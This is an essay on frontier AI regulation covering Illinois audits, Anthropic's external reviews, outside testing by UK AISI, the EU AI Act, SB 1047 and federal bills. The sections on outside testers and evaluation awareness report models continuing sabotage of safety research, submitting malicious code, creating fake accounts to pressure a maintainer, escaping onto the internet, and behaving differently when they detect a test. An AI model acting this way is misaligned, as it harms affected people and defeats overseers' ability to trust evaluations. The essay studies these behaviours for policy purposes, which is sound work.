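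The audit could still catch serious failures. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, describes a shift from making companies document their processes to making them show that the processes work. An auditor who tested Anthropic's controls might have found its eleven-month gap in screening for dangerous requests sooner. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor would also have had to decide what OpenAI's unclear table required, instead of leaving OpenAI to interpret it.

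A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for a later violation. The act doesn't punish a company for receiving a bad audit or make it follow the auditor's recommendations. But the Attorney General can sue a developer that has broken its own framework, and the audit would help identify possible violations.

### External review of Anthropic's Risk Reports

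Anthropic's policy requires more of an outside reviewer than Illinois does. The reviewer must say whether a Risk Report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees, and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. The reviewer also judges whether the redactions are reasonable.

However, the policy requires this review only when two conditions are both met. The report must cover a model that Anthropic has concluded can automate AI research, as the policy defines it, and the public version must leave out so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully decide whether to agree with it. The second condition makes some sense because anyone can criticize a nearly complete report, although nobody is obliged to. But the policy doesn't require a review of a heavily redacted report if the model is just below the threshold.

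Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, partly filled this gap. It gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review of any Risk Report, regardless of the model's capabilities, and to approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. The Trust also gained a right to regular briefings. A review that the Trust requests may be private, so the public might never learn its findings.

The table compares the two kinds of check.

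| | Illinois audit | Anthropic's external review |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the developer follow the disclosure rules and its own framework? | Is the reasoning in the Risk Report sound? |
| When it happens | Every year from 2028 | When both conditions hold, or when the Trust asks |
| Who chooses the reviewer | The developer | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval |
| Conflicts of interest | Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result | Bars financial interests for the organization, the individual reviewers and their superiors, and bars those people from having close personal ties to Anthropic staff |
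| What the reviewer sees | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents | The report with only legally necessary redactions, and answers to some questions |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | The reviewer's written report, unless the review is private |

An Illinois auditor can compare what the company published with its internal records, so the auditor is more likely to catch a lie. Anthropic's reviewer mainly reads a document that Anthropic wrote, so it is more likely to catch a bad argument. Neither has a clear right to run new tests on the model.

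Illinois auditors and Anthropic's outside reviewers also face restrictions. An Illinois developer may require its auditor to read documents on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. The act guarantees state officials only a redacted copy of the audit. Anthropic may split a report among several reviewers, in which case no single outsider would see the whole argument. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report before the reviewers receive it. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment, so the company may already be using or selling the model when they find a problem. Anthropic says it will try to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

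### What outside testers have found

Testers who use a model directly can find things they would miss by only reading documents about it. Companies decide whether to give testers access, except in the cases where European Union rules require external evaluation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, is one of the largest testing bodies. Its roughly 100 staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. They needed about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI shares its results with the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back.

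Testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) depends on the company's goodwill. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). But AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release.

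Outside tests can add results that change what readers conclude about a model. UK AISI checked whether several Claude models would sabotage AI safety research, and none did so unprompted. But when the testers started the models partway through a sabotage attempt, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. A company could publish only the first result without saying anything false, and its readers would not know about the second.

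In November 2026 METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Around the same time, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross its threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic could not be confident of this given METR's estimate. The estimate does not directly contradict the decision, because it concerns Model 4, and Anthropic's threshold depends on the overall pace of AI progress rather than on how much AI helps researchers. But the decision also affects outside scrutiny, because Anthropic's policy requires an external review only after Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed this threshold.

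UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during hacking tests in July 2026 and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI discovered this by accident. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also created fake identities. None of the attempts succeeded.

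Anthropic began its own investigation and replied that AISI had tested the model without its normal safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı*. OpenAI said the test conditions did not represent everyday use. Both replies are reasonable for ordinary customers, but testers remove safeguards to learn what the model itself will do, which matters if someone steals it or gets past the safeguards.

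### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model with this ability may deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous skills or appear more cooperative than it is. The company could then report its results honestly and still be wrong about the risk.

UK AISI runs its own alignment tests, which look for behaviour that developers did not intend. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such a test in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

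Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.2 was only 43%, but it measured something narrower. An investigator examined each test transcript with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model scored the result from 1 to 10. Anthropic counted a transcript only if it scored at least 6, which meant awareness of the test was connected to a choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic doesn't say whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

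If Mythos 5.2 behaved perfectly whenever it recognized a sandbox test and otherwise broke out as often as Mythos 5 did, it would have to recognize about 92% of the tests to bring the breakout rate down from 39% to 3.1%. Anthropic's 3.1% would then be accurate for the test, but the rate in real use could be close to 39%. This is an extreme case, and AISI's 96% doesn't establish it, because AISI used different tests and a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is. Still, the 96% makes it hard to dismiss awareness as a minor source of error.

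Some evidence suggests that awareness of being evaluated makes models look safer. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes experiments in which a model's covert harmful behaviour increased when its awareness was reduced and decreased when awareness was added. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of this awareness or because of better training.

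A model that believes it is in a test can also behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real, which a company might give as a reason to dismiss it.

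Tests can also understate a model's abilities. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in under five and a half hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI stressed that its results showed the model's minimum abilities. When a model succeeds in every attempt, the test can't show how much more it could do.

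Companies could rely less on tests if they could monitor models closely in real use and stop them before they did harm. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

A duty of honesty does little to prevent mistaken disclosures. Illinois, like California, excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, so a careful company breaks no rule if its model's behavior leads it to report something false. The law has to require competence separately. Illinois requires auditors to be competent but sets no standard for how well developers must test their models.

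### Finding auditors who are expert and independent

Outside testers make mistakes too. Anthropic found that a single partner had built all the misconfigured tests that let Claude onto the open internet. UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after an incident of its own. It tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and was able to resume most of its work by October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

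Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for company finances, but frontier AI safety has no agreed equivalent yet. Anthropic concedes that no well-established organizations or procedures exist for the reviews it wants. The act also lets an auditing firm qualify partly through experience hiring people with technical expertise. A large accounting firm could meet that condition with a few consultants, who might struggle to challenge a developer's researchers.

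The people most able to challenge a company's disclosures have often worked with such companies or hope to. Illinois forbids a developer to tie an auditor's payment to the audit's result, but the developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year. There are few large frontier developers, so an auditor that lost one as a client could lose much of its business. Anthropic's policy addresses this by ruling out reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. A regulator could also assign the auditor, or at least approve the developer's choice, as Anthropic's Trust does.

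Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for developers, argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. Evaluators could then look for awareness that the model doesn't express, and alter that awareness to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Apollo would benefit from such access itself, but experiments that Apollo's Hobbhahn describes suggest that testers who see only a model's answers can badly misjudge it.

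Government testers don't need fees from developers, but they need funding and developers' permission to test their models. The British government has backed AISI with £360 million, whereas AISI's US counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The figures may cover different periods, but the gap is large. Even a well-funded institute can't test a model that the developer withholds, as AISI found with Mythos 5.1. A legal right to test models before release would solve that problem, but the Illinois act gives no public body such a right.

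## Laws that set a safety duty the developer does not write

An auditor in Illinois will be able to report that a company broke its own safety rules, but not that the rules were too weak. A law can fix weak rules only by requiring a level of safety that the company did not choose. The European Union partly does this, and California almost did in 2024. Members of Congress have proposed three bills that would let the federal government block a dangerous model.

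### Rules, standards and prior approval

A legislature can write a safety duty as a *precise rule*, such as "do not release a model that scores above 60% on this hacking test". It can also write a *general standard*, such as "take reasonable care", and leave courts or regulators to work out what that means in each case. Or it can require *prior approval*, so that a company may not release a model until an official agrees.

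| Form of duty | Who decides what is safe | When | What they know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise rule | A legislature or agency | Before anyone has trained the model | How earlier models behaved |
| General standard | The developer, then perhaps a court or regulator | At release, and often again after an accident | The developer knows its test results; a court also knows what went wrong |
| Prior approval | A regulator | After training and before release | The developer's evidence and any tests the regulator runs |

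In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when their content is settled. Lawmakers have to settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, which takes a lot of work, but the rule is then easy to apply. A standard is easy to write, but everyone who must obey it has to work out what it requires. Rules therefore make most sense for conduct that happens often and in much the same way, such as driving. Releases of frontier models are rare, and each model can do things that earlier ones couldn't. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs in its review of a proposal for checks before release. On Kaplow's reasoning, the small number and variety of cases are a reason to prefer standards or individual approval to detailed rules.

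The hacking rule, for example, would hold back a well-protected model that scored 61% and let through an unprotected one that scored 59%. A model might also detect the test and respond by scoring below its ability. The rule's advantage is that there is no dispute over whether a score exceeds 60%, whereas a company's lawyers can argue for years about whether it took reasonable care.

In the opening case, the tests suggest but don't prove that the model is dangerous. Under a standard of reasonable care, the company could release the model now, exposing the public to the risk, and defend the decision later if something went wrong. Under prior approval, it would first have to persuade an official, so the same uncertainty would keep the model off the market at the company's expense. An overcautious official could also block a harmless model, and the people who would have benefited from it rarely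 complain because they don't know what they have missed.

Approval doesn't remove the need for a standard, because the official still has to decide how safe is safe enough.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a *systemic risk*, meaning a risk from the most advanced capabilities that could do significant harm across the EU. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate smaller models as posing a systemic risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine AI governance frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the EU covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any US state.

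The company must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. These are general standards. The act doesn't specify how much risk may remain.

The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Under its chapter on safety and security, a company goes through these steps:

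1. It identifies the risks. It must always consider four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others.
2. It divides each risk into measurable tiers, normally by what the model can do, and explains which tiers it would accept and why. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's current abilities.
3. It tests the model and estimates the risk. It must use outside evaluators too, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company can't find anyone qualified.
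4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in its evidence.
5. It proceeds only if the answer is yes. Otherwise it must add safeguards, or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model, and then assess the risk again.

The company sends the Commission its full framework and a report on each model.

Signing the code is voluntary. A company that signs can use the code to show it complies with the act, while a company that doesn't sign must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the act. Meta has the same legal duties as OpenAI, but it has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission also considers a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

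### How much of the European standard companies write

Under the code, the developer draws up the tiers and decides whether its own model falls in an acceptable one. This closely resembles California's SB 53, which enforces whatever framework a company has written, but European companies have less freedom in three respects.

Signatories can't choose which of the main risks to consider. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but as a signatory it still has to assess harmful manipulation. Signatories also have to be specific. Developer B, which promised only "appropriate" safeguards, would have to replace that word with measurable tiers. Most importantly, a company can't lower its legal duty by rewriting its framework. If developer A cut its outside testing from 500 hours to 250 the day before a release, California could do little as long as the developer justified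 the change, but the Commission could still find that it had failed to reduce the risk as the act requires.

Outsiders have written the procedure and the list of risks, but each company first decides how much risk is acceptable. The limit comes from outside the company only if the Commission is prepared to overrule that decision. To do so, the Commission would have to argue that a risk was too high under a law that sets no numerical limit, against a company that knows far more about the model.

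The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. If it has serious concerns, it can order a company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, that is €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for one violation.

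In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the act's rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but not its duties for models with systemic risk. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on sale before August 2025 comply with the act. Four months is too short to judge how strictly the Commission will use its new powers.

The act also generally doesn't cover a model used purely for internal purposes, because it applies once a company places a model on the EU market. If the company in the opening case let only its own staff use its model, the Commission might have no authority over it.

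### California's SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Before training, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and build in a way to shut it down completely. The developer would then have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. New York later dropped a similar ban from its RAISE Act.

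Courts deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered how good its protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with similar companies' protocols. A vague protocol would have counted against developer B, whereas under SB 53 it can protect the company. If a violation caused harm or an imminent danger to the public, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million.

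The bill divided the industry. Elon Musk compared AI to any other product that could endanger the public, according to Myrow's *California could be the first state to require standards*, a radio report from before the governor's decision. Anthropic, which had suggested amendments, thought the benefits of the final version probably outweighed the drawbacks. OpenAI opposed it and preferred federal rules. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called it well intentioned but ill informed.

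Negligence law already requires developers to take reasonable care. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General enforce a similar duty, in some cases before anyone was hurt. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who once worked at Google, told Myrow that developers of a general-purpose technology could hardly know "what exactly they're supposed to do". This is a fair complaint about any general standard, including negligence law, which is no more precise than the bill. SB 1047 would therefore have increased developers' legal risk from this uncertainty, but would not have created the uncertainty.

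Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might prove as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting or for important decisions. He wanted evidence-based rules that could adapt as the technology changed, but he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

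His point about small models supports a broader law rather than no duty of care, and SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. His point about where a model is used suits one that helps a bank decide on loans. It applies less to a model that can help design a weapon, because that ability is dangerous even in an ordinary chatbot. His demand for evidence and adaptability is harder to answer and remains the main argument against strict duties.

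Newsom's position has since changed. In November 2026 his administration recommended that the state, not the companies, set baseline safety standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). It also proposed letting the state limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models design their own successors, and shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that a shutdown order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

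In an analysis that runs to June 2026, CSIS found that mandatory shutdown powers were losing support, since none of the newer state bills it examined included the shutdown power from SB 1047. Five months later, California's government was proposing one again. The plan still needs approval from the legislature, which returns on December 7. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue it.

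### What three federal bills could forbid

The three main bills in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table relies mainly on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) and is current as of December 4, 2026.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
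| What the government could forbid | A model it considers dangerous | The release of any advanced model it has not approved | A model that fails federal standards or seems unacceptably dangerous, and AI development that is too fast or lacks human oversight |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval before release | Yes |
| Who tests the models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
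| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Status | Revision of a bill from July | Announced December 3 | Discussion draft |

The company in the opening case would have the most freedom under the FRONTIER Act. Verifiers would examine its work, but it could probably release the model unless the government intervened. Under the MONITOR Act, it would have to wait for permission. The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three. Evaluators would test the model before the company's own staff could use it, and the model would have to meet a standard the company didn't write.

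The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three to address the speed of development directly. The regulator could limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, or how much the company puts into developing them. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against other people.

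Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it. The July version would have let a federal official suspend a model's development or deployment, but it would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. It set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking its reporting rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Trahan's revision would leave stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte hasn't formally joined it.

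Other members of Congress want narrower powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a model, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. But the bill excludes incidents during structured tests and systems that a company doesn't offer to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so it might not have covered that attack, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model. Another bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review each powerful new model before release, with one possible 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington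 block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators have discussed combining a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models, but their draft would override state AI laws.

None of these proposals is law, and any that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January must start again. Democrats will then control at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump has encouraged self-policing and could veto a bill. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so supporters would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

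Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, much of it could take effect too late. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the Act passed, or in July 2028 if it became law in January 2027. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, thinks AI systems might be able to do essentially all the work of building their successors by the summer of 2027.

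### The case for binding duties

Supporters of binding duties argue that AI developers gamble with other people's safety. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares the pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, though people who play Russian roulette choose the risk and the public has not chosen this one. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen urged Senate leaders to let the government set mandatory standards. They argued that transparency would remain inadequate without such standards because neither lawmakers nor the public can tell whether companies are keeping their commitments.

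An opponent can reply that injured people already have the right to sue, but a lawsuit is little help after a disaster that causes more damage than the company can pay for.

Schiff makes a different argument, about competition. He says there is "too much of a collective action problem" for companies to regulate themselves, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. The two developers who each gain by proceeding face this problem, and a binding duty can solve it by making both wait.

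The third argument is that some losses are permanent. A regulator that wrongly delays a harmless model for three months can correct the mistake by letting the company release it, but nobody can correct a catastrophe that kills millions of people. This difference is a reason to lean towards delay when the evidence is doubtful.

But laws can also be hard to undo. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. A delay also does little for safety unless someone uses the time to improve the model's protections. Three more months would make the model in the opening case safer because its engineers know what protection to build. If nobody knew how to make a model safe, the same delay might only postpone the danger. The argument from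 permanent losses is therefore strongest for duties to finish a safeguard or prove that it works, and weaker for a fixed waiting period.

### Objections from immature science and outdated rules

Nobody can yet measure with much confidence how dangerous a frontier model is, and an official who relies on a poor test may block safe models and approve dangerous ones. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that a requirement for government checks before release is only as strong as the capacity of the agency that runs them. In the United States, that agency would probably be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has far less money than its British counterpart.

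The objection is serious, but uncertainty about the tests doesn't show that a model is safe to release. Developers rely on the same immature science when they make the decision themselves, and they have a commercial reason to interpret doubtful results in their favour. Poor tests are a better argument against a fixed pass mark than against letting an outsider decide. On capacity, the institute suggests that with only about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch.

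Rules also go out of date. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, as arguing that "freezing them in place won't work". He prefers a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. They could update their tests faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But developers could favour lenient verifiers, just as they could favour lenient auditors, so a government would have to license the verifiers and check their work.

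In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues recommend that governments begin by requiring developers to follow broad principles, such as keeping their systems safe and secure, while regulators closely monitor how each company complies. They say regulators should urgently build expertise in the meantime, and the law should probably become more specific over time. They base this on the assumptions that frontier risks are changing and poorly understood, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them.

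Suppose a regulator first required developers A and B to keep the risk of cyberattacks acceptably low, and A met the requirement with 500 hours of outside testing. If that testing kept finding serious flaws that shorter tests missed, the regulator could then require it of B as well. A's commitment to a specific amount of testing would no longer put it at a disadvantage, and the rule would be based on experience rather than on a guess legislators made years earlier.

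The plan is weakest in its first stage. Schuett and colleagues accept that principles give companies less certainty and cost more to enforce. If the regulator had too few experts to challenge the companies, developers would decide what "safe" meant, and the principle would work much like a framework they had written themselves. The plan also takes time, and there may not be much if AI research is about to accelerate.

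### Objections from regulatory capture and foreign rivals

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry steers its regulator towards the industry's interests. The largest AI companies have the most expertise and a lot of money, so they may shape any law that governs them. They could weaken it, or make it so expensive to obey that smaller competitors can't enter the market.

An Anthropic draft bill that leaked in October 2026 would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The government could not have blocked a model that was likely to cause $900 million in damage and injure nobody. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft put business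 interests ahead of safety and was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained sensible policies that Congress should act on.

The risk of regulatory capture is a reason to design a binding law carefully, but it is a poor reason to prefer frameworks that companies write, because companies already control those. A binding law can also limit the damage from capture. If it lets states adopt stricter rules, weakening the federal law doesn't automatically weaken the state rules. If it lets injured people sue a company that has met every requirement, they have a remedy even when the requirements are too low.

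A strict law may also hold back careful companies while foreign ones continue. Trump has cited the risk that China will catch up to argue for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). One developer that holds back can still reduce the total risk if its foreign rival behaves as before. A government can also regulate what companies sell within its borders, wherever they trained it, as the EU does. But a sales rule can't stop a foreign company from using a dangerous model at home or stop its model from attacking computers abroad.

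In response, Amodei proposes combining safety duties with measures to preserve the American lead. He wants the United States to block sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off remote access to data centres from there. If this worked, American companies would have more time to be careful. He wants the safety duties too because these measures would not stop an American company from being careless.

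### Duties that tighten as the risk grows

A law can also place more restrictions on a model the more capable it is. Amodei proposed a duty of this kind on November 30, 2026. According to InfoCom, the proposal would let the government block the training or use of a model if its abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in its safeguards. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build later ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself.

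This design partly answers the worry about holding back useful technology, because it doesn't impose the heaviest duties on models that can't do much harm. It also gives companies a commercial reason to invest in safety, since one with better safeguards could continue while a careless rival had to stop. Anthropic gave up a similar voluntary promise partly because rivals had made no equivalent commitment, and a law would remove that reason for domestic rivals by binding them too.

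The regulator would still have to measure both the danger and the safeguards, and a model that hid its abilities could stay below the limit. A law could therefore treat an unclear result as a reason for stricter duties, as several companies did voluntarily in 2025. The company in the opening case would then have to build its protections before release even though its tests were inconclusive.

Some critics think no schedule of duties is enough. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei replies that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build such systems first and the benefits could be great. He also says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI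 safely. Under a tightening duty, a regulator could reach that conclusion without waiting for Anthropic. If no developer could show adequate safeguards above a certain level of ability, none could lawfully exceed that level.

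## What disclosure, planning duties and ethics codes have achieved in other fields

California's disclosure law has been in force for only eleven months, and Congress hasn't passed any of the federal bills, so there is little evidence of how such laws change what AI developers do. Other fields have tried similar rules for much longer. Governments have published scores for restaurants and surgeons, and made factories write plans to use fewer toxic chemicals. British companies can depart from a governance code if they explain why, and professional bodies have written ethics codes for individuals.

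### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County inspectors had scored restaurant kitchens for years, but restaurants didn't have to show diners the results. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and a month later the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grades in the window. From January 1998, inspectors issued an A for a score of 90 to 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79.

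Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. They found that requiring restaurants to display hygiene grade cards raised the average inspection score by 4.4 points, or about 5%, after allowing for changes in how inspectors scored. The cards gave restaurants a financial reason to improve. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its score. Mandatory cards then raised revenue by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and lowered it by about 1% at those with a C. For an average restaurant, the gain from displaying an A was almost $15,000 a year.

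After the cards appeared, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, probably because inspectors overlooked a violation to spare them a B, so higher scores don't prove that kitchens became cleaner. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions and estimated that mandatory cards reduced those for food-related illness by about 20%, using the rest of California and other digestive illnesses as comparisons.

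This became the study's best-known result. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified debates over adopting restaurant grades and found that officials and commentators had cited the result in 61% of them. They also found that the evidence didn't support it. Before grading began, Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused by contaminated eggs from a single ranch. Illness was already falling when restaurants began posting grades. In neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades, the rate of salmonella cases fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles.

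Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading policy. The method showed the same benefit there. When they compared Los Angeles with that region, the effect of the grades disappeared.

Jin and Leslie (2019), replying to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, accept that the decline in foodborne illness in Los Angeles was not significantly different from that in the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the grades may have had benefits across the whole region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, think this unlikely, and their objection is strong. The apparent effect showed up at full strength across ten counties in the first quarter of 1998, when most restaurants in Los Angeles had no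 card yet. But Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the cards may well have changed where people ate, although nobody has shown that they reduced illness.

The cluster of scores at 90 suggests that inspectors adjusted scores near the cut-off, even though they had no obvious stake in a restaurant's success. AI companies could do the same with capability thresholds, since a company that decides whether its own model has crossed one has far more to lose from an unwelcome result.

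Restaurant hygiene grades had an advantage that AI reports lack, because the people who read them were the ones who risked food poisoning. A company that buys access to an AI model may never be harmed by a cyberattack that the model makes possible elsewhere.

The effects of disclosure are also much harder to measure for AI. Los Angeles County had between 309 and 431 hospital admissions a year for food-related illness, and researchers still took 16 years to correct the original finding. Catastrophes caused by AI are so far too rare to count, so researchers will have to assess whether disclosure prevents them by studying near misses, such as the Hugging Face attack, and changes in what companies do.

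### Report cards for heart surgeons

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons know things about their patients that databases don't record, so a surgeon could improve a score by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die.

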